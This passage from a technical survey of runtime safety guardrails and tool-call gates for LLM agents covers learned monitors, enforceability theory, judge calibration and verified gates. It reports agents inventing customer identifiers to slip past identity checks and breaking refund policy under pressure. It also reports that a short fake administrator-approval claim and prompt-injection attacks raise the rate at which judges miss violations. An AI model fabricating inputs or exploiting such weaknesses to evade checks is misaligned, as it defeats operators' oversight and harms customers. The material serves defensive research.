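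This difference in labels accounts for a gap of 37.5 percentage points. A method that scores one action at a time can drive well if its scores reflect later consequences. The perfect labels do reflect them, because the first controller learned from many simulated drives with access to the true state. The realistic judge was also asked about the future, but it had no data on what happened after each action. The useful safety information therefore came from the simulator, and ReGuard learns it there directly, without a better controller to copy.

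General-purpose models were also inaccurate when used to monitor individual actions. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the actions from which the best controller could have recovered, compared with 1% for ReGuard.

ReGuard mostly errs in the other direction, by allowing unsafe actions. It would have allowed 44% of the actions after which its own fallback failed to keep the car safe. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The optimism built into the discounted formula may contribute, although they do not test this. An operator would want the opposite bias, since an unnecessary correction usually does less harm than a crash.

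They also tested ReGuard as a guardrail that intervenes only when its monitor raises an alarm. With each of three agents of different sizes, the car reached the goal more often under ReGuard than under any rival guardrail. One rival was LlamaGuard, a text classifier, retrained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation whenever it raised an alarm, which is impossible with a real moving car. Giving it the one-step fallback trained on perfect labels did not substantially raise its success rate because, as in the road-edge example, the alarm came too late for good steering to help.

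### A shopping cart and a stubborn driver

In the shopping test, the guardrail reads the text of a simulated shop's cart page and must bring the total below 50 dollars by removing at most five items before checkout. One cart held seven items worth 469.89 dollars. An unprotected agent, Llama-3.1-8B, first removed items costing 68.50, 23.95 and 14.47 dollars. Each removal brought the total closer to the budget, but the third made failure unavoidable. The agent could then remove only two of the four remaining items, and the cheapest pair it could keep cost 50.99 dollars. The agent finished at 118.98 dollars, while ReGuard and GPT-4o both finished at 40.94.

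Over eight starting carts, ReGuard met the budget seven times, and so did GPT-4o without any special training. The three Llama models met it four or five times. With so few carts, one different result changes a score by 12.5 points, so the test is weak evidence about small differences between methods. Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well because its training data contain many similar web pages. If so, a capable model may not need a simulator for familiar tasks, though GPT-4o did badly at steering.

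In the third test, a second language model drove and the guardrail could only give it advice. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise chose a different action.

| Advice | Driver | Reached the goal: comparison | Reached the goal: ReGuard | Failed: ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | No special instructions | 82.4% | 84.9% | 15.1% |
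| At every step | Needs urgency | 42.9% | 53.3% | 46.5% |
| Only after an alarm | No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Only after an alarm | Needs urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 57.1% |

The first two rows compare ReGuard with an untrained adviser, and the last two compare it with a driver without advice. ReGuard's advice helped in every row, but the driver who needed urgency still failed in more than half of the runs when advice came only after an alarm. The adviser's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so this mainly tests persuasion. The outcome also depends on the rest of the loop, since the car still crashes if the driver ignores correct advice.

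### When one latent state fits several worlds

Pandya and colleagues treat each latent state as representing a single world state. They add in a footnote that if it could represent several, all of them must be safe, and they cite an established version of the safety value that assumes the worst case.

The choice matters because Q is calculated using an average. Suppose a delete command leads to a value of 1 if the address belongs to the test database and −10 if it belongs to the live one, and 1% of runs involve the live one. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89, so a monitor that averages allows the command. The worst case is −10, so a monitor that follows the footnote blocks it. As long as the two databases look the same, the stricter monitor also blocks every legitimate deletion.

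ReGuard's driving and shopping tests barely examine this problem, because the driving text gives the car's position, heading and distance from every hazard, and the cart page lists every item and the total. A guardrail that learns from true outcomes can still fail when its observations omit an important fact, as in the example of the robot that could not see the temperature of its pan of wax.

### Learned models of computers and phones

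A few equations can simulate the car, but no comparable simulator exists for an office computer with its email, files and company accounts. The guardrail needs a simulator that reliably reports safety outcomes, which Pandya and colleagues list as a limitation. It also learns one fixed definition of failure, and they leave adapting it to a new definition after training to future work. Several groups have tried to replace the simulator with a learned environment model, usually a language model that predicts in words what an action will do.

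*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. Before each action, a language model predicts the next screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then compares both with a list of safety policies. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its action and plan. One delayed risk is that an agent changes a computer's main Python installation to get one project running and later breaks programs that rely on the old version.

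On recorded steps from WASP, a set of prompt-injection attacks on web agents, SafePred labelled 90.6% of steps correctly and raised a false alarm on 4.5% of the safe ones. Since it was wrong on 9.4% of all steps, it must have missed more than 9.4% of the unsafe ones. Two guardrails that judge the current action without predicting its consequences were about one percentage point less accurate, at 89.4% and 89.5%, and one of them had a lower false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

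Results for complete tasks look stronger. The share of WASP tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. It rose from 87% to 99% on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm safety benchmark, which cover prompt injection and misbehaviour by the agent itself. A language model judged compliance on the OS-Harm tasks. But there is limited evidence on delayed harm, the main argument for predicting consequences. In the 44 OS-Harm tasks that test for it, the agent already complied in 41 without a guardrail, and in all 44 with SafePred. Chen and colleagues report a 35% success rate for SafePred on these 44 tasks, but that is its rate for all 100. Calculating from their other figures gives 11 of the 44 completed, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

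*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to phones. Its model reads a screenshot and a proposed tap, describes in words the screen that would follow, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task, with no fallback action. SeerGuard raised one agent's combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596, on a scale that gives most of the weight to safety.

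Much of the safety information in these systems comes from other language models. A language model wrote SeerGuard's synthetic examples of risky taps, and another added safety labels to recorded phone sessions. A small version of SafePred learned from the predictions of larger models. These labels are more like the realistic labels in the driving test than the perfect ones. Language models may be more familiar with office tasks than with steering, so these labels may be better than the realistic driving labels. Executing the actions would show whether they are.

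### Prediction errors and their cost

An inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that a system searching for the best predicted outcome may favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such predictions help. They compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction and ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based check. The safety score for office-style workflows runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent breaks limits on tools, resources or information.

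| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional advice | Safety: enforced check | Completion: no prediction | Completion: enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The enforced check improved safety for all four agents on these workflows by 3 to 10 points, but it used 6.3 times as many tokens on average. In simulated household tasks, it raised the share of runs that were confirmed safe and successful from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial. Optional advice was less useful. Agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of workflow runs and usually changed their action afterwards, but the change turned an unsafe action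 into a safe one in at most 20% of cases.

The predictions were least reliable for later steps. Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict whether the current action, or a specific later one, would break a rule. Several models found a much smaller share of the violations in later actions than in the current one, even where their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can hide this drop because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions break a rule, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time.

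The researchers also replaced the explanations that accompanied the enforced check with irrelevant text. The Qwen agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points, while its task completion fell by 10.5. They interpret this as evidence that agents do not use the content of predictions faithfully. But the check still blocked actions according to the original risk judgement, so safety could persist without the explanation. The agent lost information about how to complete the task safely. When the researchers reversed the risk judgements as well, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, so an agent can score well on safety while completing few tasks.

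These predictions take a lot of computation, which has led researchers to build smaller models. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a gated recurrent unit, the type of network described earlier, to keep a running estimate of risk from recorded runs, so it does not need a language model to predict outcomes before every action.

Another option is to execute the action in a copy of the system, which removes the prediction error for that step. Zhao and colleagues did this with the Qwen agent. They restored the current state in a sandbox, ran the proposed action there and checked the result against the safety rules. Safety was 84.7 and completion 78.3, no better than with the learned predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. An accurate check of the next state has the same weakness as the one-step monitor for the car, because it can approve an action that leaves no safe way to continue.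 To detect such actions, the sandbox would also have to try possible continuations, including replies from people and services that the operator cannot copy.

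## A payments assistant: what a gate before each tool call can enforce

A payments assistant can always decline to pay, which makes it easier to protect than a car that is too close to the edge of the road. The car has no safe action left, so a check on its next step comes too late. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a check before each tool call can enforce when doing nothing never breaks a rule.

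Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user, under three rules:

- Never email private personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing more after the user has withdrawn access.

### Soundness and transparency

Ray's gate allows, blocks or replaces each proposed tool call, based on the call and a record of all earlier calls that took effect. It may use a score from a judge, usually another language model, for facts it cannot determine itself.

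A gate is sound if the calls that take effect never break the rule, whatever sequence of calls the assistant proposes. It is transparent if it leaves every compliant sequence unchanged. Neither property is enough alone, because a gate that blocks every call is sound and one that allows every call is transparent.

A sound gate enforces the cap for every possible sequence of proposals, so its guarantee does not depend on the network that produces them. The cap holds even if an attacker has planted instructions in the assistant's input or the assistant's hidden state has left some certified set.

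### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule if and only if two conditions hold. First, every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterward. Second, the gate's record, together with any facts supplied to the gate, is enough to determine whether the proposed action would be that step.

The condition about definite steps goes back to Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a study of execution monitors. These are programs that check each step of another program and stop it before a step that would break a rule. A monitor's decision can depend only on the steps already taken and the next one, so it can enforce only rules whose violations show up in those steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file.

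The two conditions are sufficient because the gate checks each action before it happens and blocks it if, given the record so far, it would break the rule. Blocking has no effect outside the gate, so it can't cause a violation. The gate never blocks an action in a sequence that complies with the rule.

A transparent gate can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step. Suppose an endless run breaks the rule, but after each step it could still have continued in a way that complied. At each step, the gate's record is the same as in one of those compliant runs. The gate has to allow the step in the compliant run, so it allows every step of the forbidden run too.

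The revocation rule only requires the gate to remember whether the user has withdrawn access. The cap requires a running total for each recipient and day. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an assistant that supplied its own date could start a new day's allowance at any time.

Ray also asks when software can check a set of rules in advance, for example to find out whether a rule could ever block anything. If the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, and can test them for zero, no program can determine this in every case, though a gate can still enforce the rules. Caps are easier to analyse because the totals only rise. With a cap of 500 and payments in whole units, the program can treat all totals above 500 as one value, which leaves only 502 values to consider. It also needs to check only one recipient, because the same rule applies to each one separately.

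*Soteria* (2026) and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describe working systems that check proposed tool calls against formal rules in this way.

### Payments that must eventually be confirmed

A rule might require that every payment eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the assistant pays a supplier and ten more steps pass without a confirmation, the rule is not yet broken, because the confirmation could still come at the next step, and the same is true after a thousand steps.

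The gate has to allow or block the payment as soon as the assistant proposes it. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, it cannot reverse it. If it blocks the payment, it also interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come at the next step. So no gate can be both sound and transparent for this rule. Schneider gave a similar example, in which a monitor cannot guarantee that customers receive the service they have paid for.

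Ray compares gates with edit automata, more powerful monitors that can hold an action and release it later. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. This works only if the payment can wait, and it would fail if the confirmation were a receipt that the supplier sends only after being paid.

An operator can sometimes choose a related rule that a gate can enforce. For example, the gate could block any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at a time, though it does not guarantee that every confirmation arrives.

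A deadline would make the violation definite, but a gate still could not enforce the rule. If each payment needs a confirmation within three days, the rule is broken when the third day ends without one, and a gate cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) handles such cases by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Under its definition, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes at an action it can prevent. For instance, a monitor can ban logins for a fixed time after a system failure because it can block the logins, even though it could not prevent the failure.

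Schneider adds that the monitor must receive every relevant step. A rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that its author has identified, and the author may miss obscure ones. If the payments assistant can also run programs, one of them might send an email without using the email tool.

### A fallible judge for private data

The gate cannot enforce the privacy rule with a counter, because the rule depends on whether a message contains private personal data. Ray therefore uses a judge that scores each message from 0 to 1, and the gate blocks messages that score at or above a threshold. The gate can now err by allowing a violation (a miss) or by stopping a harmless message (a false block).

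Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to find the lowest rate of false blocks that any decision rule with the same information can achieve for each rate of misses.

The chance of missing at least one violation also grows with the number of messages. Suppose one in ten proposed messages would break the rule, the judge misses 5% of those, and its errors are independent. Over 20 messages, the probability that at least one violation gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)²⁰, or about 9.5%.

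An operator can choose the threshold using a method called conformal risk control. It requires n examples that are known to break the rule. The threshold is the k-th lowest of their scores, where

k = (n + 1) · δ / H, rounded down

δ is the acceptable probability that a run contains a violation, and H is the number of decisions per run. With 99 known violations, δ = 0.1 and H = 1, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If no scores are tied, the gate would miss nine of the 99 violations.

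With 20 decisions per run, k is 0.5, which rounds down to 0, so the gate has to block everything. The operator would need at least 199 known violations to avoid this. The guarantee holds on average, assuming future violations resemble the known ones.

Ray's test results varied widely with the data. On 60 hand-written tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed 6% of violations and blocked 3% of compliant calls. On 132 instructions from AgentDojo, Gemma-2-9B with the same target missed 1% of the attackers' instructions but blocked 78% of the users' ordinary requests. With a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything, because calibration used only half of the 35 attack instructions, which was too few.

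The judges were at a disadvantage on the AgentDojo instructions because they didn't see the surrounding conversation. In a separate test, Ray made 123 pairs. The two items in each pair had the same tool call and text, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than 50%. When the judges also received the source, the 7-billion-parameter judge ranked 97% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half, and a 3-billion-parameter judge ranked 56% correctly.

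However, the source of information does not settle whether the user authorised the action. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice, which requires the agent to look up her account number. They studied a signal based on how much an action depends on outside text compared with the user's request.

In 24 matched cases, they moved one necessary detail from the user's message to a legitimate tool result. This made the same authorised action look more like an attack in every case. On average, it shifted the signal further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

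Attackers can also influence a judge directly. Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the text the judges read and kept the threshold at 0.5. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges, including a rise from 23% to 80% for Gemma. Results for the other three, including Claude Opus 4.5, were inconclusive. The same claim would not affect the cap or the revocation rule, because the gate enforces them without a judge.

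### How blocking changes the next proposal

If a block always ends the run, runs recorded without a gate can show what the gate would have done. *SafeMCP* (2026) explains that such a gate only cuts the run short and leaves the steps before the block unchanged. But an assistant that continues after a block may reword its message, choose another tool or give up, and runs recorded without a gate do not show which it would do.

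Ray illustrates this with a small invented model. The assistant's first proposal gets a high score in 40% of runs and a low score in the rest. High-scoring proposals break the rule with probability 0.8, and low-scoring ones with probability 0.2. Without a gate, violations occur in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of runs.

Based on the logs, blocking every high-scoring proposal would seem to leave violations in only 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of runs. But after a block, the assistant makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score and breaks the rule with probability 0.6. Blocks occur in 40% of runs, so the true rate is 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 36%.

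To keep violations to at most 5% of runs, a gate that stores the first score has to block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number has to block 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold has to block 1.14.

Ray also proves that the judge's scores and logs from ungated runs are not, in general, enough to determine the best gate's cost. Two assistants can behave identically when no gate intervenes, even if one would stop after a block and the other would try a new violation.

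To test gates on a working agent, Ray ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, through 949 AgentDojo runs that contained attacks:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks by blocking most calls. In the 560 office-work runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the smaller judge still blocked 85% of the calls and reduced task completion from 26% to 16%. The larger judge's reduction in attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

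Ray then repeated the 389 runs from the other three environments and compared each run with its counterpart. With the larger judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 succeeded only with it. With the smaller judge, the figures were 34 and 5. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent. Some may instead come from ordinary variation between runs, since 45 attacks succeeded against the ungated agent in these environments the first time and 38 the second.

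Results on fixed examples predicted results in live runs poorly. On fixed instructions for tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.84, while the 3-billion-parameter judge scored 0.44, which is below chance. In live runs, the smaller judge reduced successful attacks from 25 to 3 out of 105, while Gemma did not clearly reduce them. The thresholds probably explain much of this difference, because the smaller judge blocked 60% of calls and Gemma at most 3%. The AUROC figures also come from only five attack instructions.

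Many agents fail to complete the task after an action is blocked. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated airline and retail customer service. A verifier could reject an action and explain why, and the agent could then revise it. Among runs with a blocked action, the success rate was 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks and close to zero on complex retail tasks. Agents also got around identity checks by inventing customer identifiers. After three attempts, the system accepted the agent's last proposal even if it broke the rules, so this verifier was not a sound gate.

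Giving feedback with each refusal may also help agents complete their tasks. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 70.9% with a gate that gave feedback on each refusal, and 68.9% with a gate that only refused. Only the gate without feedback lowered the completion rate significantly. No refused call took effect.

A block can also affect later checks. Ahad and colleagues tested a version of the AttriGuard guardrail in which an intervention could change whether a later sensitive call received the usual security check. This would violate Schneider's requirement that the monitor receive every relevant step.

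These reactions can change how much work the assistant completes, but they cannot make it exceed the cap, because a sound gate enforces the cap for every sequence of proposals, including those that follow a block.

### From the cap to the bank balance

The cap limits what the assistant does, but the user also cares about how much money is left in the account. The calculation below is original to this report. It caps the day's total payments, because Ray's cap applies to each recipient separately and would let two recipients each receive the full amount. Ray's theory also covers caps on totals.

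Suppose the cap is 500 a day, and the assistant proposes payments of 200, 200 and 150:

| Proposed payment | Total if allowed | Decision | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | Allow | 200 |
| 200 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| 150 | 550 | Block | 400 |

The world claim is that the balance stays at or above 100 throughout the day, so the failure set contains every world state with a lower balance. The account starts the day with 700, and the two permitted payments reduce it to 300. A direct debit that the user set up months ago then takes 350. This leaves a balance of −50, so the world claim is false even though the gate worked correctly.

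Reading the balance before each payment would not have guaranteed a better result, because the debit came after both payments. In Basin and colleagues' terms, the gate can at most observe the debit. The gate could hold back enough money to cover later debits only if it had an upper limit on their size.

The claim does hold if outside debits total at most 100 that day. The assistant can spend at most 500, so the balance cannot fall below 700 − 500 − 100 = 100. With a starting balance B, a cap c and a limit D on outside debits,

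lowest balance ≥ B − c − D

Incoming money can only raise the balance. The formula covers only one day, since the assistant can spend another 500 the next day. If the account starts that next day with 400 and outside debits are still at most 100, the cap has to be 200 or less to keep the balance at 100 or more.

The formula also depends on how the transfer tool works. The gate counts only the amounts in the calls, so it misses anything else the bank deducts. If the bank charges 2 for each transfer and the assistant makes 100 transfers of 5, the payments total 500 and the fees 200. The balance falls from 700 to zero without any outside debit. The gate would also undercount if the bank carried out the same request twice after a timeout.

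The user could make the limit on outside debits easier to guarantee by giving the assistant a separate account that nobody else can take money from. D would then be zero, and an account that started the day with 700 would stay at or above 200 that day.

A sound claim about the balance therefore combines a rule on actions with facts about the tools and the surroundings:

- Rule on actions: the assistant's transfers total at most 500 that day.
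- Tool contracts: a transfer runs only after the gate allows it and lowers the balance once, by exactly the stated amount. No other tool available to the assistant can take money from the account.
- Bound on outside influences: everyone else takes at most 100 from the account that day.

With a starting balance of 700, these statements imply that the balance never falls below 100. In Zave and Jackson's formula, D, S ⊢ R, the rule on actions is the specification S, while the contracts, the outside limit and the starting balance belong to the domain knowledge D. The gate can enforce the rule, but someone has to check the domain knowledge against the bank's service and the account.

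## Gates in working systems: tool contracts, database state and measured effects

A gate can enforce a payment cap using only the amounts in the tool calls and a running total. Customer-service rules often depend on other facts, such as who owns an order or whether a flight has left. Researchers have built several gates for such rules, and these gates differ mainly in which facts a rule can use.

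### What a rule can mention

The simplest rules constrain only the arguments of the proposed call. *Soteria*, which describes a system of the same name, includes rules that a product's price must be positive and that an email must have a subject. A gate can check these rules without storing any state.

A rule can also restrict the sequence of calls. For example, a shop's agent must identify the customer before it changes an order. To enforce this, the gate must record earlier calls and usually their results.

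Some rules depend on the state behind the tools, such as the contents of a database. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, which supports such rules. For example, one rule lets an agent request an order's details only if it has already found a customer by email and that customer owns the order. The agent has not opened the order yet, so the record of calls may not show who owns it. Agent-C finds the owner with a read-only function that the tool's developers supply.

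Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) use a simpler design in *Reason Less, Verify More*. Each gate is a short program that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call.

| System | Facts a rule can use | Where the gate gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria | Arguments, earlier calls and their results | Its record of the run |
| Agent-C | The same, plus the state behind the tools | Its record, and queries it makes when the agent proposes a call |
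| Gates by Reddy and colleagues | Arguments, the database, and which records the agent has read | The database and the current session, just before the call runs |

All three groups tested their systems on airline tasks from τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench. In these tests, a language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

### A cancellation rule, from English to a blocked call

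One rule in the airline's policy is that the agent must check that no flight in a reservation has already been flown before it cancels the reservation. Soteria's developers express this as

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, for every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ to the NoFlown tool must have named the same reservation and returned "true". The sign ≺ means "came before".

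Soteria first has the language model write a plan of possible steps and the conditions for taking each one. In the paper's example, the first draft looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was 24 hours or less. A verification program called Dafny then checks every path through the plan. The path that ends in a cancellation never calls NoFlown, so Dafny rejects the plan and the model has to repair it.

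Dafny's only information about what the tools do comes from their contracts. In Soteria, a contract has a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. For common procedures, the planner can also use ready-made plans that Dafny has already checked. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed with these ready-made parts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The agent can still depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also checks each call during the run. Suppose the customer wants to cancel reservation RES123:

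1. The agent looks up RES123. No rule restricts this call, so the monitor allows it.
2. The agent proposes the cancellation. The monitor provisionally adds the call to its record and searches for an earlier NoFlown call on RES123 that returned "true". It finds none, so it blocks the cancellation and tells the agent to call NoFlown first.
3. The agent calls NoFlown on RES123, which returns "true".
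4. The agent proposes the cancellation again. The formula now holds, and the tool runs.

The monitor only has to search a list of past calls, which takes very little time compared with running the language model.

### Checking a refund against the database

Agent-C checks each tool call when the model writes it, without a separate plan. It uses a logic solver to determine whether the run could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. Unless the solver finds that it could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool call and keep the earlier text. This requires token probabilities, which closed-model providers do not expose, so Agent-C has to prompt closed models again.

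In one test, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account and threatens to complain. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal, although its instructions included the policy. Agent-C's rule checks the database to see whether the payment method matches the one on the order. With this rule, the agent refused the refund and passed the customer to a human.

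Agent-C can also express rules about later steps, such as closing every file after opening it. These rules have the same limit as Ray's rule about confirming payments. If the agent stops without closing the file, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

### Violations, task success and cost

The table shows results with and without each system. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks, and those used here mostly involve files and documents.

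| System, model and tasks | No violation: without | No violation: with | Success: without | Success: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 64.0% | 100% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 82.0% | 100% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
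| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 87.7% | 100% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 55.8% | 100% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The 100% scores are good evidence that the gates work as programmed, but they do not independently show that the agents followed the airline's policy. Both systems block calls that break the encoded rules, and the scores also count violations of encoded rules. In addition, Soteria's developers corrected some rules and added others while auditing their results.

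If runs with violations count, Opus completed 18.6% of the Toolathlon tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without it, even though its score was higher with Soteria. On airline and retail tasks, it completed more with Soteria whether or not those runs count. Much of the retail gain seems to come from the plan rather than from blocking. Without a plan, Opus made the expected database change in only 57% of the tasks that required a change, and it often handed the customer to a human instead.

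Verified plans alone did not prevent every violation. With plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations in 50 airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the monitor reduced both counts to zero.

Soteria's advantage over simpler gates is also less certain than the main results suggest. In a single run of the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 60% with Soteria and 50% with AgentSpec, which checks calls against rules but makes no plan. In a second test, with five runs and fewer attempts at each plan, the averages were 50.8% with Soteria, 48.0% with AgentSpec and 35.2% without a gate. The margins of error for Soteria and AgentSpec overlapped.

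Agent-C's developers also wrote 17 retail scenarios in which the customer tries to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful task in 29% of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task from about 3 to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Opus, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria reduced Opus's cost on them from 97 to 43 cents.

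### Gates that read the database

The airline tools in τ²-bench carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. When Reddy and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message. An operator reading the record of such a run could easily think it had succeeded.

Of the four gates, one blocks cancellations that the policy forbids, one checks baggage changes, one stops the agent from changing the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it. With these gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

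Blocking can increase success because a forbidden change often ruins the task. If the agent cancels a reservation that it should have kept, the database is wrong whatever the agent does next, but if a gate stops the cancellation, the agent can still complete the task correctly. The results fit this explanation, since success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, while the smaller change on the other 24 could be due to chance.

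Reading the database also protects against customers who lie. In one task, the customer gives a false time to make a reservation look eligible for cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs across several configurations, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

Soteria's rule for the same policy could be easier to get around. It allows a cancellation if an earlier call to a time-difference tool returned 24 hours or less. The published formula checks that the agent gave this tool the right booking time, but not that it gave the right current time. An agent that believed a customer's false claim about the current time could therefore satisfy the rule after the 24 hours had passed. Like Ray's daily cap, the rule needs a trusted clock.

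A gate that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with a correct solution to each task. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were part of a correct solution. If a gate crashes, their system lets the call through, whereas Agent-C discards a call that its solver cannot approve.

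The gates did not help on retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes. Success on eight of these tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, partly because of a bug in a gate. With GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test. They have also tested the gates only on the tasks they used to develop them.

### When a blocked agent fails to recover

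Sah and colleagues found that checking actions almost never improved overall success by much. Their verifier was the same language model as the agent, given different instructions, rather than a fixed program. Over 2,970 runs, they compared agents with no verifier, with a general verifier, and with a verifier that also received the safety rules. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 22.7%, 25.3% and 23.3% of airline tasks respectively. The agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because they also planned in a separate step. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax.

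At most 5.3% of runs were both successful and free of violations in any setting with a verifier, and at most 2.6% without one. The verifier therefore did not cause the low rate, but it did little to raise it.

The effect of being blocked is harder to determine. Among agents with a verifier, 18.7% of runs succeeded when the verifier had rejected something but no tool had returned an error, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither problem and 7.7% of runs with both. Harder tasks may cause more rejections and errors, so these differences do not show how much the blocks themselves reduced success. The near-zero recovery rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks is based on only three safety rejections. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, concludes that the verifier tax needs independent replication.

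Even a reliable gate cannot ensure that the agent finds another way to finish the task. In one task that Reddy and colleagues studied, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

More than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures on retail tasks involved made-up or unsupported identifiers. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that allows an identifier only if an earlier tool result contained it. Soteria has similar rules for reservation numbers. But a customer's name and postcode should come from the customer, so a gate would also need a record of the conversation to catch these invented details.

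### A flight that leaves after the check

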